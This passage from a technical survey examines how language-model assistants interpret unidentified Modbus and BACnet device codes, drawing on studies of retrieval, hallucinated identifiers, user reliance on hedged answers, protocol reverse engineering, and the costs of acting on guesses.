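An assistant can also query the equipment itself. *IndustriConnect* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of adapters that connect language models to industrial protocols. The adapters use the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets an assistant list the available tools and call them. The four fields in each response contain a success flag, the data, the reason for any error, and details such as timing.

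Xavier and colleagues tested the adapters for the Modbus, MQTT and OPC UA protocols. In 210 runs they made deliberate mistakes, such as reading an invalid Modbus register or an OPC UA item that did not exist, and the adapters returned a properly formed error every time. The tests used simulated devices on one computer and did not involve a language model, so they do not show whether a model would report the error or invent a value. The researchers did not test the collection's BACnet adapter.

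An error from the device is good evidence that a register cannot be read. A successful reading of a Modbus register returns only its contents, such as 47, so the meaning still has to come from a register map. Xavier and colleagues note that work on real plants often begins with only part of that map. OPC UA is more helpful because a client can browse the items on a device, and the items' names may describe them.

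### The closest industrial test

Sharma and colleagues tested whether documentation helps a model summarize real BACnet traffic. They ran a compressed version of Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model, on their own computer and gave it 19 packets that had triggered security alerts. People familiar with BACnet rated the summaries from 1 to 5 for accuracy and for how much useful information they contained.

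The researchers compared four versions of the system. The first received only the packet. The second also received passages from the BACnet standard, found by similarity search. The third used the name of the packet's service (the type of operation it requests) to look up a description of that service. The full system combined this lookup with an improved search, which took the three most similar passages and kept the one that shared the most keywords with the packet.

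| Added to the packet | Accuracy | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.86 | 3.18 |
| Passages found by similarity | 4.60 | 3.26 |
| Service description found by name | 4.89 | 3.23 |
| Service description and improved search | 4.89 | 3.63 |

Plain retrieval made the summaries less accurate because some of the passages were irrelevant and misled the model. The lookup avoided this, but accuracy was only 0.03 points higher than with no documentation. Over 19 packets, that difference adds up to about half a point per rater, so it could easily be due to chance. Informativeness rose more, from 3.18 to 3.63. The improved search may account for much of that gain, since the lookup alone added only 0.05. The paper doesn't report how many raters there were or how much they disagreed.

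The test provides little evidence about how models handle unknown numbers, because software had already decoded the packets into names. In one example, the input included "writePropertyMultiple (16)", "present-value (85)" and an object named "AC-100 Server room temperature setting". The model did not need the meanings of 16, 85 or analog output 28, which helps explain the high accuracy without documentation. The new setting was given as 100 with no unit, and the model wrote "100 units" instead of inventing one.

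Ku, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Threat Identification for the BACnet Protocol Using Large Language Models*, also used a parser to turn packets into descriptive sentences before the model processed them. Their system, which uses the small model Mistral-7B, classified packets as normal or malicious with 95% accuracy. Three quarters of the test samples were attacks, so a program that always answered "attack" would have scored 75%. Using ordinary software for the decoding, as the earlier study did, is sensible in a working system, but it doesn't show how well a model can use a manual to interpret a bare number.

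### When the search returns the wrong page

Larger experiments with programming interfaces show how much a poor search can harm a model's results. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) introduced CloudAPIBench, a set of 622 short programming tasks that each required a call to a particular function in Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services. A call was valid if it matched the function's documented name and arguments.

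The researchers counted how often each function appeared in The Stack v2, a large public collection of program code. They classed functions with up to 10 appearances as rare and those with more than 100 as common. They then gave GPT-4o one page of documentation per task, using a search they set to find the right page only half the time. The table shows the percentage of valid calls.

| Documentation | Common functions | In between | Rare functions | All |
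|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.66 | 78.67 | 38.58 | 66.40 |
| Always one page | 54.63 | 53.33 | 47.94 | 51.45 |
| Only when needed | 94.15 | 82.00 | 55.43 | 74.60 |

Documentation raised the share of valid calls by about 9 points for rare functions but lowered it by 39 points for common ones. When GPT-4o was always given a page, about half its calls were valid in all three groups, which is roughly how often the search found the right page. This suggests that GPT-4o usually followed the page, even when it could have written the correct call without it. If so, a row for the wrong register could badly mislead a model, especially if nothing in its training contradicts the row.

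In the last row of the table, GPT-4o first wrote a call without documentation. The system fetched a page only if the function did not exist or if GPT-4o had given any part of its name a probability below 0.8. It fetched pages for about 3% of the common functions and 51% of the rare ones. Overall, this raised the rate of valid calls by 8.20 points compared with using no documentation.

This way of deciding when to search would be less useful for interpreting codes. Checking for nonexistent functions works because the model writes the function name itself, but a technician's question already contains the code, so the check can't catch a wrong meaning. The remaining signal is the model's confidence, which She and colleagues found uninformative on the medical questions where retrieval helped most. Deciding when to search matters less with an exact lookup, because it is much less likely to return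 an irrelevant page.

Jain and colleagues also tested which parts of the documentation help, using StarCoder2-3B, a small programming model, and always supplying the right page. Without documentation, 42% of the model's function calls were valid. The function's name or a description of its purpose raised this to about 53%, while a list of its arguments raised it to 87%. The full page raised it to 89% but used 13 times as many tokens as the list. For a code, the equivalent of the argument list is the registry entry, including any counting rule, rather than a general description of the device.

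These results are from 2024, but newer work also supports the value of structured documentation. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) tested models on programming interfaces that had changed and found that such documentation improved results more than using a larger model or prompts that encouraged reasoning. Models still tended to fall back on outdated usage, and some code that adopted the change still contained errors. In one example, a model used a nonexistent integration rule, "genz-malek", probably a misspelling of the real rule "genz-malik". A similar mistake in an object number could produce the number of a different, real object.

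### When the model disregards the right page

Sometimes a model's answer follows what it learned in training even though the input contains the right information. Kourani, Antonov and colleagues (2025) tested this with business processes in *Knowledge-Driven Hallucination in Large Language Models*. They chose four processes that models probably know well, such as handling a sales order, and made two altered versions of each, one with the steps reversed and one with the steps shuffled. The reversed sales order begins with a confirmation to the customer and ends with the customer's first inquiry.

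Ten models had to produce a formal diagram of each process from either a written description or a summary of event logs. The researchers compared each diagram with the ordinary, reversed and shuffled versions of the process. They counted a diagram as a clear hallucination when the input described an altered process but the diagram most resembled the ordinary one.

The researchers ran 80 tests on altered processes with descriptions as input and 80 with logs. With the usual prompt, they found 27 clear hallucinations from descriptions and 20 from logs. When they told the models to disregard their background knowledge and rely entirely on the input, the numbers fell to 13 and 10. Structured data and the stricter prompt both reduced hallucinations, but neither eliminated them. Even with the stricter prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro turned the reversed log of the sales order into a diagram that scored a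 perfect match with the ordinary process.

Strong general ability did not prevent the problem. With the usual prompt, the diagrams Gemini 2.5 Pro made from descriptions had an average similarity to the correct version of 0.80 for ordinary processes, 0.33 for reversed ones and 0.11 for shuffled ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The effect of the stricter prompt varied by model. On logs, it raised the overall average from 0.65 to 0.82 for OpenAI's o3 but lowered it from 0.53 to 0.49 for Grok 3 Fast.

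The altered processes made little practical sense, so a model may have treated them as mistakes to correct. Vendors' tables are arbitrary but not absurd, so models might follow them more readily. A model is probably most likely to ignore a private table when the table reuses a well-known number. If a boiler's manual defines fault 404 as a blocked filter, the model may still interpret it as "not found". Type 200 has no comparably strong association to override the table. Both predictions are untested, because Kourani and colleagues did not test codes.

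A model may also follow the documentation but choose the wrong entry. In *Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Pavel, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to write a program that turns off a car's windshield wipers when the hood is open. The program had to use named signals from a public automotive registry. If it failed, the researchers returned the error messages and let the model try again, up to four times.

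When the prompt contained only the task, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Codex all invented signals. When it also listed 20 real signals, they stopped inventing signals but used Wiping.System.Mode instead of the correct Wiping.Mode. Born and colleagues saw something similar with medical codes, where retrieval nearly eliminated nonexistent codes but the output still often disagreed with the answer key.

Once the prompt included a partly written program, GPT-4o finally succeeded after two corrections and GPT-4.1 after one. Codex never succeeded and eventually responded that the task was impossible with the listed signals. The other seven models, all small, produced no sensible program with any prompt. The study covers a single task, so its success rates mean little, but it gives a clear example of a model choosing a similar entry from a correct list. The models could also use errors from the failed programs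 to correct themselves, whereas a wrong meaning for object 3012 would produce no such error.

### Missing, outdated and mismatched manuals

If the right entry is not in the documents, neither a better search nor a model that follows the documents more closely will help. The spreadsheet that defines object 37 may exist only on an installer's laptop. In that case, an exact lookup can return "not found", but not the name of the pump or tank.

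Outdated documents are harder to notice because a search of them still returns an answer. Sharma and colleagues took their passages from the 2020 edition of the BACnet standard, and Ku and colleagues also used rules from that edition, which predates the two object types that ASHRAE approved in 2022. *Beyond Document Retrieval* notes that checks against a registry also depend on the registry being current. With an outdated copy, software could reject a new code as nonexistent.

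Keeping both editions does not solve the problem if the search cannot tell them apart. Two editions of a manual may be nearly identical, so their passages will have similar embeddings. *TSG Suggester* (2026), a paper on troubleshooting guides for cloud services, describes near-duplicate guides as a source of confusion in retrieval. An engineer who finds one guide cannot tell that another exists and may be more current.

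The newest manual may also be the wrong one, because equipment can stay in use for many years without an update. A lookup therefore needs a key with several parts:

key = vendor + product + version + code.

For the text messenger, the product part has to distinguish Modbus models from BACnet models, since virtual object 3012 exists only on the Modbus models. "Object 3012 reads 47" supplies only the code. If the software guesses the other parts, it can retrieve a genuine entry for a different device, and the answer will cite a real manual.

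Even with the right manual, the technician needs the site's list to find which machine is slave 12. If someone renumbers the slaves and doesn't update that list, an accurate lookup will send the technician to the wrong machine.

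## What should a technical assistant do with a number it cannot identify?

An assistant that lacks the table for a code can still give a useful answer. It can explain what the number shows, what a public standard adds and which document would settle the rest. For "object 3012 reads 47", a good reply might be:

> I can't tell what object 3012 is from its number. The reading of 47 has no unit, and neither BACnet nor Modbus gives 3012 a fixed meaning. If this is BACnet, 3012 is probably an instance number, and the object's type would narrow down what kind of value it holds. If it is Modbus, the manufacturer decides what the register contains. Could you send me the make, model and firmware version, or the line for 3012 in the point list? I suggest not changing any settings based on this number until we know what it is.

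The technician could learn a little more from the standards by knowing where the number came from. If 3012 were a full 32-bit BACnet identifier printed by a tool, it would decode to type 0, instance 3012, which is an analog input. The technician still couldn't tell from the standard what the input measures.

The device model matters because only the Modbus versions of the text messenger have a virtual object 3012. Once the technician names one of those, the assistant can look up the object, which counts slave 12's missed responses, and explain what to check. According to Control Solutions Minnesota, the box reports exceptions (error replies from a device) separately, through reliability codes numbered in the 2000s, and these point to a configuration error. For missed responses, the technician should start with slave 12's power and cabling. The appendix doesn't specify when the count resets,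 so the 47 could date from an old fault, and the technician can also check whether the number is still rising.

Other replies are less useful:

| Reply | Example | Effect on the technician |
|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | "I can't identify this object." | Has to work out which details are missing |
| Confident guess | "Object 3012 is a temperature, currently 47 °C." | Looks for a heat problem |
| Guess with a vague warning | "This is probably a temperature, but please verify." | May look for a heat problem, and doesn't know what to check the guess against |
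| Partial answer and a request | The reply above | Knows which document or detail to find |

### How people respond to expressions of doubt

Vague warnings do have some effect. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on four of the eight, and a fourth group had no AI. In two of the AI groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but").

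| Group | Same answer as the AI | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| General hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure", made people significantly more accurate than no hedges, while general ones, such as "it's not clear", did not. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, so this is only weak evidence for preferring first-person hedges. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again.

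Even with hedges, many people accepted wrong answers. When the AI was wrong, people in the first-person group answered correctly 52% of the time if it hedged and 44% if it didn't. People without the AI got the same questions right 65% of the time, probably because nearly all of them searched the web. Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than others. Hedges that appeared mainly on wrong answers might work better.

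People find it hard to spot a wrong answer from its explanation. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people estimated the chance that a model's answer was right. With the models' usual explanations, these estimates separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of about 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right from wrong. A paragraph about how plant-room sensors work could therefore make "3012 is a temperature" more convincing without adding evidence.

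The researchers also simulated an assistant whose wording matched its internal confidence, by keeping only the ratings where the two agreed. People's estimates improved, but their own answers to multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, probably because most lacked the expertise to find a better answer, whereas a technician with a manual can do more with a warning. Matching wording to confidence helps only if the confidence is informative, and a study by She and colleagues found that it often wasn't on specialist questions.

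Sources seem to help users more than explanations do. *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. This supports having the assistant name the manual and quote the relevant row.

More detailed displays of uncertainty are not necessarily better. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) showed 192 people AI answers to hard medical questions, with either no uncertainty score or a score for the whole answer, each reasoning step or each word. Scores for each word made people agree with the AI more often, and scores for each step made them check outside sources less. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The three displays also had different graphics and methods of calculating uncertainty,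 so the level of detail may not explain all the differences.

Asking users for more information can make them check the response less carefully. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday tasks such as choosing a smart lock. Half of them first answered two questions from the assistant about their preferences. They then spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each response, compared with 81 seconds for the others, and accepted 52% of the faulty responses unchanged, compared with 39%. The responses may also have suited them better, because the others got responses based on randomly chosen preferences. But this can't easily explain why the people who answered questions pointed out only 23% of the errors in the parts those questions covered, compared with 37% of the errors elsewhere.

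These were consumer decisions, but a technician who has just typed in a model number might also trust the next answer too readily. The assistant should therefore repeat the model number it used and quote the manual's entry, so the technician can easily notice a lookup for the wrong device.

### When a guess is useful

Sometimes nobody can supply the table because the manufacturer has closed or the installer has lost the point list. A refusal then leaves the technician with nothing, and a guess may be the only way to make progress. An engineer who can test a guess may also want one to save time.

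A guess is a legitimate hypothesis only if it has evidence from the data, a stated alternative and a test that could prove it wrong. Suppose the technician has a day of readings for object 3012, and they are all whole numbers that never decrease. The assistant could suggest that the object counts events, add that it might instead be a slowly rising temperature, and propose reading it every minute while the plant cools overnight. A drop from 47 to 46 would rule out a simple counter, but a drop to 0 would not, because counters can reset. Two more readings of 47 would fit both explanations.

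The conclusion shouldn't go beyond the evidence. These readings could support calling the object "a counter", but not "missed responses from slave 12". When a model invents a meaning, it usually gives the object a specific name that the evidence doesn't support. The test should also only read values, because changing a setting to see what happens could cause the damage the technician wants to avoid.

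The system in *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* applies some of these requirements to Modbus traffic. GPT-4o first labels a message as normal or critical. In a second step, it has to copy word for word the parts of the input that support the label, and it can suggest a change that would reverse the label. The researchers then repeat the classification on the copied parts alone, on the input without those parts, and on the input with the suggested change. This tests whether the cited evidence affected the label, but not whether the label is right.

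### How SEMPRE infers the meaning of fields

Protocol reverse engineering works out the format of undocumented messages from captured traffic or from the programs that process them. *SEMPRE* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines OpenAI's o3 model with evidence from a running program.

SEMPRE runs the program on a message and records which instructions use each byte and which loops process it. If the program always loads two bytes together and uses the result to decide how much to read next, those bytes are probably a length field. The model then proposes up to five ends for each field, and SEMPRE discards divisions of the message that fit the recorded evidence poorly. If a field seems to contain a message in another protocol, SEMPRE divides that message too.

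Next, the model labels the fields. It can choose from five types, such as integer or string, and six functions, such as length or checksum, or leave a field as unknown. The system keeps the labels the model marks as high-confidence and uses them to improve the field boundaries in another round.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and reach 1 only if both are perfect.

| System and messages | Boundaries | Types | Functions |
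|---|---|---|---|
| SEMPRE, eight well-known protocols | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| o3 alone, eight well-known protocols | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| SEMPRE, three undocumented protocols | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| o3 alone, three undocumented protocols | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.43 |

Evidence from the program seems to help considerably, though the comparison with o3 alone is rough. Xu and colleagues put o3's boundary score below 0.50 on two protocols in their introduction, but report 0.70 and 0.80 for the same protocols in a later table. On the well-known protocols, SEMPRE was right about 96% of the time when it named a function, but it found only 61% of the functions, so most of its errors were omissions.

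SEMPRE still missed about a quarter of the fields in the well-known protocols, correctly identifying 4,822 of 6,465. For one industrial protocol, DNP3, the recorded evidence was so long that the model received less than 10% of it. When the prompt told o3 not to use prior knowledge of the well-known protocols, its score for functions fell from 0.74 to 0.43, which suggests that some labels came from that knowledge rather than from the program's behavior. The test on undocumented protocols used only 26 messages, and the protocols' source code is on GitHub, so it might have been in o3's training data.

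The paper also reports results for five messages labelled "BAC", presumably BACnet. The scores are identical to those for DNP3 in another table, so they may be a copying error and are poor evidence about BACnet.

A confident mistake can also affect later rounds because SEMPRE treats confident labels as fixed. Xu and colleagues say in their introduction that they proved the process reaches a local optimum, but their detailed analysis supports only the weaker claim that it eventually stabilizes if the confident labels are reliable and no accepted change makes the interpretation less consistent.

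Even perfect scores would not solve the technician's problem. SEMPRE could label the field that holds 47 as an integer, but none of its types or functions distinguishes a temperature from an error count. Telling them apart would take other evidence, such as a program that displays the value next to a name.

### Describing a value and changing one

Even a guess marked as uncertain can be treated as fact. If someone copies "possibly a temperature" into a point list as "temperature", a later lookup will return it as a genuine entry. An agent, a program that uses a model to choose and carry out actions, can also act on a guess before anyone reads the warning. One precaution is to store the source of each meaning in a separate field, so that software can distinguish guesses from entries in the manufacturer's table.

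People can correct a wrong description before anyone acts on it, but writing to a misidentified register changes the equipment right away. An agent might write 21 to a register that it takes for a room temperature setpoint when the register holds a fan's minimum speed. Restoring the old value may not undo the damage if a heating coil has frozen in the meantime.

Modbus and BACnet have separate commands for reading and writing. Software can therefore let an assistant read an unidentified register but block writes to it until someone confirms its meaning. A block in the software is safer than an instruction in the prompt, which a model may not follow. The Modbus attack detector avoids the problem because it only observes traffic.

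A calculation with invented figures shows why reading and writing need different rules. Suppose getting the point list costs $10 of the technician's time and always gives the right meaning. A wrong description wastes $60 of work, and a wrong write causes $3,000 of damage. A test costs $3, catches nine out of ten wrong guesses and never rejects a right one. If a guess fails the test, the technician gets the point list. The table shows the average cost per code.

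| Approach | Reading, guess 70% likely to be right | Reading, guess 10% likely | Writing, guess 70% likely | Writing, guess 10% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the guess | $18.00 | $54.00 | $900.00 | $2,700.00 |
| Test the guess first | $7.50 | $16.50 | $95.70 | $281.10 |
| Get the point list | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |

For example, testing a 70% guess before writing costs an average of $3 for the test, $2.70 for the point list when the guess fails, and $90 for the 3% of cases where a wrong guess passes. Testing is cheapest only for reading, and only when the guess is fairly good. For a private code, where a guess is much less likely to be right, getting the point list is cheaper even for reading.

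Acting on an untested guess is better than getting the list only if the guess is more than 83% likely to be right for reading, or more than 99.7% for writing. These thresholds are like the confidence thresholds proposed for scoring models, and an assistant could apply them only if it could reliably estimate how likely its guess is to be right.

The calculation assumes that the point list exists. If it doesn't, the technician can still identify some setpoints without writing to an unknown register. One way is to make a small, safe change to a setting on the equipment's own control panel and see which register changes with it.
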